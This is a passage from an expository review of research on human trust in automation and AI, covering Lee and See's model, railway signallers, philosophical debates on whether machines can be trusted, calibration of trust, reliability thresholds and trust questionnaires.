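- **From process to performance.** A driver who knows that the camera needs to see the lines can predict that the system will fail in snow, without having to try it.

Inferring how a system works from its performance is useful but can easily go wrong. A year of successful lane-keeping on the motorway is equally consistent with the system "seeing the road" and with it detecting only painted lines, so the driver cannot tell from that record which is true. The difference appears only when the lines become unreliable, and a mistaken belief could then be dangerous.

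Lee and See distinguish two kinds of conflict that reduce trust. The first, poor correspondence, occurs when what the operator infers about the machine does not match its observed behavior. A driver might gather from the manual that the car will slow down before a sharp bend, and then find that it does not. The second, poor coherence, occurs when the grounds for trust do not fit one another. An advertisement might present the car as driving itself, while an alarm sounds whenever the driver's hands leave the wheel.

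Lee and See's evidence on coherence comes mostly from research on organisations. John Gabarro found in 1978 that trust suffered particularly when managers' actions did not fit the intentions they conveyed. Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth argued in 1993 that enforcing procedures that demonstrate reliability may not win a company trust if people's real concern is its values. For automation, Lee and See cite work by Jens Rasmussen and colleagues, according to which unexpected behaviour can undermine an operator's trust even when the machine performs well.

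Like the pump's harmless faults, a harmless surprise can be a good reason to lose some trust, because it shows that at least one of the operator's beliefs is wrong, though often not which one. If the car briefly steers towards an exit and then corrects itself, the driver has to wonder whether the camera is faulty, the system works differently from what they assumed, or it was not meant for this road.

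Lee and See report that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds and volatile when it rests on only one. A driver who knows only the system's record has only that record to judge by when the car first drifts over a line. A driver who also knows that the system uses a camera may notice that the sun was low, decide not to use the system at sunset, and continue to trust it at noon. In research on couples, Rempel and colleagues similarly concluded that trust based on a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based only on the partner's reliability.

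However, an additional ground helps only if the operator has separate evidence for it. If the driver's understanding of how the system works came entirely from its good record, a single failure will damage both grounds. Trust can also be stable but mistaken, since a driver who firmly believes in the manufacturer's good intentions may explain away failures that should cause concern.

### How information becomes trust

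A driver can have all this information and still trust the system too much or too little. Lee and See argue that people turn information into trust through analytic, analogical and affective processes, which influence one another.

In the *analytic* process, a person reasons from evidence to a conclusion. Some organisational theorists treat this as a calculation of expected value, in which people estimate how likely each outcome is and weigh the possible gains against the losses. The driver at the road works reasons analytically when concluding that it is time to steer by hand because the camera needs clear lines and there are none.

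Lee and See regard this as a better guide to how much people ought to trust than to how they come to trust. Studies of expert decision makers show that they seldom calculate consciously or compare every alternative. Still, some evidence suggests that understanding has an effect. Victor Riley found in 1994 that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. If people judged the machine only by how often it failed, knowing about the fault would make no difference, but someone who understands the fault can work around it.

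The *analogical* process takes less effort. The person puts the automation in a familiar category and gives it the trust that usually goes with that category. People trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. Similarly, the driver may trust the lane-keeping system because the one in their last car worked, or because a friend recommends it.

The best evidence for this route involves hearsay. People respond more slowly to a warning system that gives false alarms. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that gossip that understated the false alarm rate counteracted this, even though participants could hear the alarms for themselves. In another study that Lee and See cite, people thought a television set that showed only news provided better content than a general-purpose set, apparently because they saw it as specialized.

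Trust of this kind can collapse when the category no longer applies. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found in 2002 that trust between people whose roles had been defined by a binding contract fell substantially once the contract was removed. The driver who trusts the new car because of the old one could lose trust in a similar way if the two systems turn out to work differently.

The *affective* process works through feeling. One sudden jerk of the wheel can make a driver uneasy about the system before they have worked out what happened. Lee and See consider this the most important process, and think feelings influence reasoning about trust more than the reverse. After a fright, for example, a driver may read the manual looking for faults.

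Much of their evidence comes from neurology. Patients with damage to a particular part of the prefrontal cortex can still reason well but make poor decisions. In a gambling task, they pursued immediate rewards and ignored the long-term consequences. Healthy players showed a strong skin response, a sign of emotion, after a large loss, but the patients did not. The healthy players also began to show this response before making risky choices, and started to avoid those choices before they could say that the choices were risky.

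These results make it plausible that feelings guide reliance, but the players were choosing between gambles and had no machine to rely on. A brain-imaging study by James Rilling and colleagues (2002) is more relevant because it included a computer partner. Participants repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Activity in the orbital frontal cortex rose when either a human or a computer cooperated, but activity in the anteroventral striatum rose only when the cooperative partner was human. If these patterns reflect feelings of trust and goodwill, as Rilling and colleagues suggest, people feel only partly the same towards a cooperative machine as towards a cooperative person.

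The form in which operators receive information also affects their trust. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Zuboff's book who used to judge the boiler by its sound, its smell and the colour of the fire. After computerisation, the operator said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." The screen may have shown the boiler's state more exactly, but it lacked the cues that had made the operator feel sure of it. Zuboff found something similar at a bank branch, where staff kept filling in paper tickets after a new system had made them unnecessary. Staff first said they needed a backup, but the operations manager later explained, "You need something you can put your hands on."

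### Railway signallers and their automation

Most experiments on trust in automation use students who are new to the system. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) instead observed experienced UK railway signallers at work. The signallers supervised Automated Route Setting (ARS), which sets routes for trains according to the timetable and decides which should go first when trains run late. They seldom switched ARS off completely, but often stepped in to force or prevent a particular decision. Because ARS does not show which route it will set next, they had to rely on experience to know when to step in.

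The study covered 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. Balfe and colleagues observed each workstation three times, always from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so that its traffic would be almost the same each time. Every five seconds, the observer noted whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or having "quiet time", such as chatting or making tea. Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale, including "I trust ARS".

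The signallers behaved very differently from one another. On average, they spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring (ranging from 16 to 73 per cent across sessions), 9 per cent intervening (1 to 19) and 22 per cent in quiet time (4 to 66). Their overall trust in ARS was neutral. They all agreed that it performed well under normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves.

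To relate trust to behaviour, Balfe and colleagues grouped the signallers by comparing those at the same workstation. They left out repeat observations and two sessions with significant disruption, which reduced the sample to 19. The eight signallers who intervened least were more likely than the five who intervened most to say that they trusted ARS, understood how it worked and understood why it made its decisions. These groups differed on two of the three statements about understanding, but on only one of the six about reliability and competence. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to find it easy to understand what ARS did. None of the answers was related to how much the signallers monitored.

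Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust in such systems may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory.

The uniformly high reliability of ARS could explain much of this result. If every signaller agrees that ARS works well under normal conditions, that belief cannot explain why some intervene more than others. Muir and Moray could find a strong effect of competence because they gave the same operators both good and bad pumps, whereas Balfe and colleagues compared different people using one dependable system. The two results could both be true if reliability strongly influences whether people trust a system at all, and understanding explains the remaining differences among users of a reliable one. If ARS became unreliable, signallers would presumably trust it less, however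 well they understood it.

This does not explain everything, because the signallers did disagree about some aspects of competence, such as whether ARS was as good as a signaller. But the test statistics for the two statements about understanding (2.85 and 2.78) were only slightly higher than the one for the statement about relying on ARS to function properly (2.43), and with 13 people in the comparison, that gap means very little. None of the differences would remain statistically significant after the usual correction for testing 19 statements at once.

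Nobody tested whether the signallers who claimed to understand ARS really did. Those who intervened least were more likely to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", even though Balfe and colleagues describe it as giving no indication of the route it will set. Perhaps signallers who liked ARS tended to agree with anything favourable about it. Intervention was not very consistent either. One signaller, observed twice at the same workstation on days when it was reportedly running smoothly, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

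### Is purpose one ground or two?

The signallers' questionnaire had no statement about what ARS was built to do. Its two statements about faith measured whether signallers were confident in ARS when they were unsure of a decision or had no reason to expect it to cope. A signaller could have that confidence without any view about the designers. The omission reflects a more general difficulty, which is that Lee and See use "purpose" for several things: the designers' reason for making the automation, whether people use it as the designers intended, and the operator's perception that it has "a positive orientation" towards them.

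Performance, process and purpose can each refer to facts about a system or to its operator's beliefs, which may be wrong. A system's actual record may differ from the one its operator remembers, its actual method from the one the operator imagines, and its designers' intentions from what the operator perceives them to be. Trust depends on the operator's beliefs, but whether that trust is appropriate depends on the facts. Researchers can address the objection that these grounds mix facts with beliefs by saying which they mean.

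A more serious problem is that intended use differs from goodwill. Benevolence, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires attachment to a particular person. The designers of a lane-keeping system have never met the driver, and their company built it to make money. At most, the driver can believe that the designers cared about drivers in general. That is closer to having acceptable values, and Mayer and colleagues treat shared values as part of integrity, whereas Lee and See put them under purpose.

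It would be clearer to ask separately whether the operator is using the system for what it was made to do and whether its makers meant it to serve people in the operator's position. The driver who answers messages behind the wheel is not using the system for what it was made to do, however much the manufacturer cares about safety. If a navigation system is designed to send drivers past the shops of paying advertisers, a driver who follows its directions is using it as its makers intended, but has good reason to trust it less.

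## Whether a machine can be trusted in the way a person can

In Lee and See's scheme, a machine's purpose takes the place that goodwill has in trust between people. Some philosophers think that nothing can replace goodwill, so people cannot trust a machine at all, and that researchers have measured something else in pilots and plant operators. The field took many of its predictions from studies of couples and colleagues, and those predictions may fail if trust in a machine differs from trust in a person.

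### The argument from betrayal

The objection rests on a distinction between reliance and trust that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Suppose someone has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, and may count on the new security guards to scare off anyone who would do it again. They are relying on other people's fear, whereas trust would mean relying on their goodwill. Baier also mentions the neighbours who used Immanuel Kant's regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

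Baier was writing about people. Applied to machines, the argument runs as follows.

1. Trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, leaves a person open to betrayal as well as disappointment.
2. Only an agent with goodwill or commitments towards people can betray them.
3. Machines have neither goodwill nor commitments.
4. People can therefore rely on machines but cannot trust them.

In *In AI We Trust*, Mark Ryan (2020) applies a version of this argument to artificial intelligence. He disputes a European Commission expert group's proposal that people should be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. These conditions are enough for trust on the "rational" account, which treats trust as a prediction, but Ryan thinks this account describes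 only reliance. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this may predict his behaviour very accurately, but they would hardly say they trust him.

Ryan thinks two other accounts describe trust, but that AI meets the conditions of neither. On the *affective* account, the trusted party acts out of goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. He argues that AI systems feel nothing, so they cannot be moved in this way. On the *normative* account, the trusted party ought to do what the other person expects and deserves blame for failing. Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash caused by a fault in a self-driving car's software on the grounds that the car made its own decisions. He limits the argument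 to systems built for specific tasks.

Part of this dispute is about words. Human factors researchers use "reliance" for a behaviour, whereas these philosophers use it for something that includes expecting the machine to work. In Lee and See's terms, a pilot who feels confident in the autopilot but flies by hand trusts it without relying on it. Ryan would say that the pilot has confidence, which is one part of trust. Ryan could agree with Lee and See on every fact about this pilot, but they would still disagree about whether a machine can wrong the person who depends on it.

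### Trust without goodwill

One reply is that machines lack goodwill but trust does not require it. Lee and See's definition of trust, for instance, does not mention goodwill. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) cite the philosopher Simon Blackburn's observation that we often trust others without knowing much about their psychology, as long as we think they can do the job.

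Ordinary speech seems to support this reply. In *Trustworthy AI*, a response to their critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) point out that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one that hasn't passed a safety test in years. But people don't talk this way about everything they count on. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Jim Everett, Scott Claessens and colleagues (2026) report that participants in a study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The moon is more dependable than any AI system, so the participants must have had more in mind than dependability.

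How people use the word "trust" cannot alone settle whether it applies to machines, because people may be mistaken about AI. Ryan would call their trust misplaced. Pepijn Al, in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, accepts that some people experience an attitude of trust towards AI, and that people also trust animals and institutions, but still argues against applying the concept to AI. A better argument for the broader definition is that restricting trust to agents also limits our ability to distrust anything else, according to *Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023). A railway signaller who has learned to be wary of the route-setting software would need another word for that wariness.

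Kelp and Simion also attack the first premise directly. They cite the official motto of the United States, "In God we trust", and argue that a perfectly good and all-powerful God could not betray anyone. This is a good counterexample to the claim that trust requires a risk of betrayal. It is weaker evidence that trust doesn't require goodwill, since believers who trust God presumably count on God's goodwill.

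Anyone who gives this reply has to accept that a machine cannot betray the person who trusts it. If a lane-keeping system drifts over the line, the driver has reason to be disappointed and to trust it less in future, but no reason to resent it.

Some of Baier's account still applies to machines. She analyses trust as leaving something one values in another's care, usually with some discretion about how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has gone beyond what the parents entrusted to him, and is untrustworthy as a babysitter however much goodwill he has. A navigation system can exceed its role in the same way, for instance by changing the destination when the driver asked only for a faster route.

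### Trust in the makers

Another reply is that people who claim to trust a machine really trust the people behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users, who can be held to account. Ryan himself accepts trust of this kind. In his view, eBay's customers rely on its website and algorithms to work, but trust the company and its staff to protect them from fraud. Fei Song (2023), in *Network of AI and trustworthy*, holds that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

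This reply explains why a driver should be suspicious of a navigation system whose makers take money from advertisers. But the original objection still holds in full, since the machine itself is still only reliable or unreliable. The reply also fits some of the evidence poorly. In Muir and Moray's milk plant, distrust of a faulty pump did not spread to an independent component. If the operators had been judging the designers, a bad pump should have made them more suspicious of the rest of the plant, unless they assumed someone else had designed it.

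Kelp and Simion object to Song's version because a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine in it works reliably. Song's account would then imply that people should trust a network that discriminates against them.

### Machines that fail to do what they should

Simion and Kelp reply that machines do have norms to meet, because they have functions. A heart that doesn't pump blood properly is malfunctioning, even though it never made a commitment to pump. An artefact's *design function* comes from what its designers intended. Its *etiological function* comes from the useful things that earlier examples of the same kind did, which help to explain why people still make them. On this account, an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the norms that come with its functions.

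Simion and Kelp illustrate the difference between design norms and etiological norms with a system for diagnosing cancer whose flawed design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. The system does everything its design requires, so it meets its design norms. But such systems continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours, so this one fails a norm that comes from its etiological function. Where the two kinds of norm conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological one.

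Kelp and Simion use these norms to argue that it may even make sense to speak of betrayal by a machine. They borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley about a colleague who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. The others can reasonably predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they have no right to demand it, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't. On this view, betrayal requires an expectation about what someone *should* do. People can have such expectations of a diagnostic system because its function sets a standard for it.

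Calling a machine's failure to perform its function a betrayal seems to stretch the idea too far. A failing heart also falls short of its function, but its owner would not literally accuse it of betrayal. A machine's function sets a standard it can fail to meet, but Ryan's normative account also requires that the machine be a suitable target for blame, and having a function doesn't make it one.

A system's function can also conflict with its user's interests. The philosopher J. Adam Carter objected that YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching, might perform it perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that the system would then be trustworthy *when it comes to keeping people watching*. This answer is consistent, but it means a trustworthy system may do nothing for its user. Since Lee and See define trust in terms of the user's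 goals, a viewer who wants accurate information should not trust the system, however well it performs its function.

Commitments are another possible source of norms. Hawley held that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever one's motives for fulfilling them. Simion and Kelp doubt that a machine's commitments can come from its design. If they could, a diagnostic system designed to crash whenever it encountered a simple tumour would keep its commitments perfectly by crashing. They also point out that a self-driving car could avoid breaking any commitment by never agreeing to take anyone anywhere.

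Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Explicit commitments like these avoid the problem of bad design, because outsiders can compare what the system does with what the company said it would do. But the company made the commitment and is to blame if the system breaks it, so this reply leads back to trust in the makers.

The objection is right about blame, but it doesn't show that operators lack the attitude Lee and See describe, or that the attitude has no effect on what they do. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy will help companies escape responsibility for it. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for their decisions in a simulated drone strike when an AI system assisted them. That makes the worry more plausible, but the assistance reduced their sense of responsibility, not the word "trustworthy", and they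 might have felt the same if everyone had called the system "reliable".

### Intention, mutuality and attribution

Lee and See agree that one cannot simply apply findings about trust between people to machines. They identify differences in intention, mutuality and how people attribute trust.

Loyalty, benevolence and shared values are central to trust between people, but automation has no intentions of its own. Lee and See partly resolve this by arguing that a machine embodies its designers' intentions. They add that people may attribute motives to a machine anyway, especially if it has human characteristics such as speech. An operator's trust can therefore depend on intentions the machine does not have.

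Trust between people, unlike trust in a machine, is also mutual. Two colleagues are each aware of the other's behaviour and trust, and one may act reliably to win a favourable response. This can make it sensible to trust a person somewhat more than their record justifies. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who notes that people can trust someone with an indifferent record. Otherwise, parties who had broken their word before could not make peace treaties. Trust may encourage the other side to deserve it. An operator's trust does not make a pump work better, so the only benefit of trusting it beyond the evidence is to find out more about how it performs.

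The difference in attribution concerns what people base their trust on and when. Trust in a machine need not follow the order that Rempel and colleagues proposed for couples, but Lee and See do not regard this as a fundamental difference, because trust between people doesn't always follow it either. Members of temporary groups have to trust one another before they have observed much, and organisational researchers call this "swift trust". In teams that work together online, all types of trust seem to emerge at the start. A new operator and a pump may therefore be more like two strangers assigned to the same job than like a couple.

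### The same partner under two descriptions

To find out whether people trust a machine differently from a person, an experimenter has to keep performance the same for both. Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Mundy and Gerard Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, did this with a simulated pasteurisation plant much like Muir and Moray's. Operators could control the pump themselves or delegate it, some to an automatic controller and others to what they thought was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases.

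Trust developed similarly whether operators thought their partner was a person or a machine, and it fell quickly in both conditions when the partner's performance declined. In the first experiment, operators in both conditions also delegated more to a partner they trusted, but the link between trust and delegation was weaker when they thought the partner was a person.

The second experiment suggested a reason. Operators were more likely to hand the pump over to a human partner if they thought they seemed untrustworthy to that partner. No such link appeared with the automatic controller, which makes sense because a controller doesn't form opinions of its operators. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that operators working with automation may also feel that the final responsibility is theirs, while operators working with another person may think they share it.

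The design shows that what people believe about a partner can change how they use it. It shows less about trust in real colleagues, because the supposed operator behaved exactly like a machine. A real colleague might have explained a mistake or asked for help, and either could have affected trust.

### The expectation that machines are perfect

Lee and See report a related result from Dzindolet and colleagues (2002), who found that people were more likely to disuse an automated aid than a human one, even though they said they preferred the automated aid. Their explanation is that people initially expect automation to perform perfectly, and may reject it when they see it make a mistake. The same mistake by a human adviser does not violate that expectation. Later research on people's aversion to algorithms examined this pattern.

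*An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust* (Joel Elson, Douglas Derrick and Luis Merino, 2021) summarises a review by Madhavan and Wiegmann that supports this explanation. According to that review, people tend to see automation as nearly perfect and humans as fundamentally flawed, and they notice more of automation's errors.

However, Elson and colleagues also cite research in which people initially distrusted automated systems but trusted people they had just met. These findings are easier to reconcile if trust is more than an estimate of performance, because someone could then expect a machine to be very accurate and still feel uneasy about depending on it. Responsibility could also help explain why Dzindolet's participants disused an aid they said they preferred, since a person who makes an error by following a machine may expect to take all the blame.

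### Social responses and human-like design

People may treat a machine socially even when they know it is a machine. In experiments during the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people applied many of the rules of human interaction to computers. People tend to like others who resemble them, and Lee and See describe a similar pattern with software. Dominant users preferred software that used the wording "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Everett and colleagues cite more recent work in which people in virtual reality conformed to the moral judgements of AI avatars, as they do to those of a human group.

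These results show how a feature unrelated to a machine's accuracy can affect how people receive its advice. They are weaker evidence about reliance, because accepting a program's style differs from letting it run a plant. The early experiments also used older computers, which people may no longer find socially engaging.

Elson and colleagues tested what happens when people cannot be sure what their partner is. They asked 48 students to imagine being stranded in a desert and then on a reef, and to rank a list of items by their importance for survival. Each student made a ranking alone, then could see a partner's ranking and discuss it in a chat window before submitting a final one. To raise the stakes, the researchers told the students that they would get credit for taking part only if they ranked at least 75 per cent of the items correctly, though in fact everyone got the credit. They also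 told the students that the partner was a human survival expert, when it was actually a chatbot that drew on explanations written by survival experts.

At the end, the students said whether they thought their partner had been a human or a chatbot. Those who thought it was human reported more trust. Expert knowledge made the partner seem human, while very fast replies, unnatural phrasing and a need for exact wording made it seem like a machine.

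The experiment cannot show that people trust humans more than machines, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to believe that the chatbot was a human or a machine. A student whose questions the chatbot misunderstood had reason both to doubt that it was human and to distrust its advice. Students who recognised the chatbot had also discovered that the researchers had misled them. Because the trust questionnaire asked about deceptiveness and suspicion, some of their lower trust may have been a response to the deception.

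Elson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated a human adviser on video as more trustworthy than an animated avatar. Their ratings did not depend on whether they thought a person or an AI system controlled the avatar. Another study they cite found no difference in behaviour towards human and computer teammates, although brain activity differed.

Human-like design can also preserve trust in a system that is becoming less reliable. This is a bad property in safety-critical systems, because an operator's trust should fall when the system gets worse. For example, a friendly voice on a failing autopilot could keep the pilot from taking over.

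### Which findings about people carry over

Trust in machines most clearly resembles trust in people in that it responds to performance. In a study by Lewandowsky and colleagues, operators quickly lost trust in a failing partner whether they thought it was a person or a machine.

People's general readiness to trust other people only partly predicts their readiness to trust automation. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two in England, so either one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Another study found weaker correlations in Germany and Singapore. Researchers therefore cannot use someone's trust in people as a substitute for measuring their trust in machines.

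Perceived goodwill matters much more for some machines than for others. Everett and colleagues cite a study of 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust in systems such as Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for systems such as autonomous killer drones. One would expect this result if people care about a system's apparent values when it could harm someone or make a moral decision, even if the system has no values. But the wording of questionnaires may exaggerate how closely trust in machines resembles trust in people, since participants who complete a widely used scale of trust in automation have to answer whether "the system has integrity".

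People's stated trust in AI may also differ from how they use its advice. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their moral judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. The philosophical objection might predict the lower ratings, but it gives no reason to expect people to ignore the advice.

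Findings about trust between people are least likely to apply to machines when they depend on how the other party responds to being trusted. Economists often measure trust with a game in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. When both players are people, the first has to judge whether the second will resist the temptation to keep the money. Some researchers have put an AI system in the second player's position. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do, so a player who sends it a large sum may be predicting how someone programmed it to respond, rather than whether it will resist temptation.

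## When trust matches what a system can do

Operators usually trust a machine less when it performs worse, but they can still trust it too much or too little. When a pilot loses confidence in an autopilot after a rough flight, the pilot's trust may match what the autopilot can do better or worse than it did before. Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches capability.

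### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See graph *calibration*, the match between trust and capability, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical. Trust equals capability along a diagonal line, with overtrust above it and distrust below.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose a pilot flies with several autopilots, from poor to excellent. With good resolution, the pilot's trust varies as widely as the autopilots do. With poor resolution, the pilot trusts the excellent autopilot only slightly more than the poor one, so trust forms a nearly flat line on the graph. The pilot judges a mediocre autopilot correctly, where that line crosses the diagonal, but overtrusts worse ones and distrusts better ones. People seem to differ in resolution. Lee and See cite two studies in which some people's trust changed substantially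 with the automation's capability and other people's changed relatively little.

*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A pilot with high *functional specificity* may trust the autopilot's altitude hold but distrust its landing mode, whereas a pilot with low functional specificity has a single level of trust in the whole autopilot. Trust with high *temporal specificity* changes with the system's capability from moment to moment, while trust with low temporal specificity reflects only long-term changes.

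Temporal specificity depends partly on how quickly trust adjusts after a failure. But trust should also change when conditions do. If an aircraft flies into icing, for example, a pilot who waits for the autopilot to fail before trusting it less adjusts too late. To adjust in time, the pilot has to know how icing affects the autopilot, and training can help. Lee and See cite work in which air traffic controllers trusted their decision aids more appropriately after learning how the aids' reliability depended on the situation.

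### An aid that works better by day

An example shows why specificity matters. An operator watching a security camera decides whether each moving shape is a person, and a software aid gives its own answer. The aid is right 90 per cent of the time by day and 60 per cent by night, while the operator alone is right 75 per cent of the time in both. Half the cases occur by day and half by night.

| What the operator does | Correct by day | Correct by night | Correct overall |
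|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on the aid | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Always relies on the aid | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Relies on it only by day | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Relies on it only by night | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |

Trust can match an aid's average reliability and still bring no benefit. The aid is right 75 per cent of the time on average. An operator who believes exactly this has an accurate view of the aid as a whole, but has no reason to prefer its answers to their own and gains nothing by following them.

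The same is true of any mixture of relying and not relying that ignores the time of day. Let *d* be the share of daytime cases in which the operator relies on the aid, and *n* the share of night-time cases. Relying raises the chance of a correct answer by 15 percentage points by day and lowers it by 15 by night. Since each half of the cases counts equally, the operator's overall accuracy is

75 + 7.5 × (*d* − *n*) per cent.

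Accuracy depends only on how much more often the operator relies on the aid by day than by night. An operator who relies on it in 80 per cent of cases at all hours gets 75 per cent right, and so does one who relies on it in 20 per cent. If the operator relies on it in 80 per cent of cases by day and 60 per cent by night, accuracy rises only to 76.5 per cent.

The right policy also depends on the operator's own ability. An operator who was right only half the time should rely on the aid even at night, and one who was right 95 per cent of the time should never rely on it. Neither would gain from distinguishing day from night. Specificity helps when the aid is better than the operator in some conditions and worse in others.

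An operator who could always tell which of the two answers was right would do better still. If the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's, at least one answer is right in 97.5 per cent of daytime cases and 90 per cent of night-time cases, or 93.75 per cent overall. Nobody could reach this figure without more or less knowing the answers already, but it is the upper limit on the accuracy possible from choosing between the two answers.

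### The 70 per cent estimate

According to the best-known estimate, by Wickens and Dixon (2007), an aid that is less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than no aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how Wickens and Dixon reached that figure.

Wickens and Dixon collected 16 studies that compared people working with an imperfect aid to people working without one. In all of them, participants could see the raw data and knew the aid made mistakes. Wickens and Dixon gave each of 35 comparisons a score of 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if it made no significant difference. (A few comparisons between several levels of reliability scored 2 or −2.) They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero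 at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

Participants in these studies could have ignored the aid and used the raw data, so it is a little surprising that an aid could do harm. Presumably it harmed those who followed it when they should not have, or those it distracted from something else. The 70 per cent threshold therefore depends partly on how people behave. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold at around 75 per cent and note that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

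Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. Their line crossed zero at 65 per cent reliability, with a confidence interval of 39 to 72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped. For instance, people did much better on a simple visual search task with an aid that was 67 per cent reliable, while people operating a drone alongside other tasks tended to do worse with one that was 64 per cent reliable. All the negative effects came from two studies by the same research group with very similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

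A single threshold is unlikely to hold across tasks, partly because operators differ in skill, as the day-and-night example showed. Most of the participants were not experts in the task. Rein and colleagues point out that experienced air traffic controllers already perform so well that even an aid with 80 or 90 per cent reliability might get in their way. The balance between false alarms and missed events also matters, as does workload, because a busy operator has less time to check the aid's answers.

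Reliability is also hard to define for some tasks. Rein and colleagues examined Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft will come too close to each other. In tests with traffic from the Washington control centre, its best score was 96 per cent with credit for every pair of aircraft it correctly did not flag, and 19 per cent without that credit. The first figure is too generous because many of those pairs were so far apart that no controller would have worried about them, but the software surely deserves credit for some pairs that nearly came too close. Its score can therefore be far above or far below the threshold, depending on which pairs are counted.

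Lee and See discuss the level of reliability below which people's trust falls rapidly, which studies have put at 90, 70 and 60 per cent. They conclude that no single level of reliability leads to distrust and disuse, because trust also depends on when failures happen, how serious their consequences are and whether the operator expected them.

### How researchers measure trust

To say whether trust matches capability, researchers have to measure both. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, review many ways to measure trust. Questionnaires are popular because they are easy to obtain and use. But changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine it, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examined how researchers use one popular scale.

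Jian, Bisantz and Drury published that scale in 2000. They asked people to describe trust, rate how closely various words related to trust and distrust, and judge how similar pairs of words were. From the responses, they developed a questionnaire of 12 statements, some about trust and some about distrust.

Chancey and colleagues instead started from theory, adapting an older questionnaire on trust in computers to fit Lee and See's three grounds for trust. They used statements about perceived reliability to measure performance, understandability to measure process, and faith to measure purpose. As in the signallers' questionnaire, faith is a poor measure of purpose.

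Researchers often use these questionnaires as if they measured the same thing, but a 2024 analysis found only a weak relationship between them. It used ratings from 129 students in four flight simulator experiments at Old Dominion University. Trust scores on the Jian scale predicted all three of Chancey and colleagues' grounds for trust, with small to medium effects, but distrust scores predicted none of them.

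The choice of questionnaire could change an experiment's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, students reported more trust on the Jian scale when they had three tasks than when they had two, but about the same trust on Chancey and colleagues' questionnaire. In another, a heavier task load affected trust scores on Chancey and colleagues' questionnaire but not on the Jian scale.

The relationship may be weak partly because all the experiments used the same alerting system at a high but imperfect level of reliability. The two questionnaires would probably have agreed more closely if participants had rated both good and bad systems. But many experiments on trust look for effects as subtle as those in the simulator, and the disagreement is a problem for them.

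### Is distrust a separate attitude?

Lee and See treat distrust as trust that falls short of a system's capability. The 2024 analysis instead found that trust and distrust on the Jian scale were separate factors, only loosely related, so a student could score high on both. An earlier study of the scale had also found two factors. Sheridan cites another analysis, by Lyons and colleagues, which suggests that trust and distrust may be independent, as in the phrase "trust but verify," which describes someone who has both.

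These results could have other explanations. The distrust statements are worded negatively, and people who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on both trust and distrust, which can make a single attitude look like two. The questionnaire may also be too general. Its statements cover the system as a whole, so someone who trusts the camera aid by day and distrusts it by night has reason to agree with both kinds of statement. Lee and See's account already allows trust to vary with conditions in this way. Researchers could test this explanation by asking about day and night separately and seeing whether trust and distrust then became opposites.

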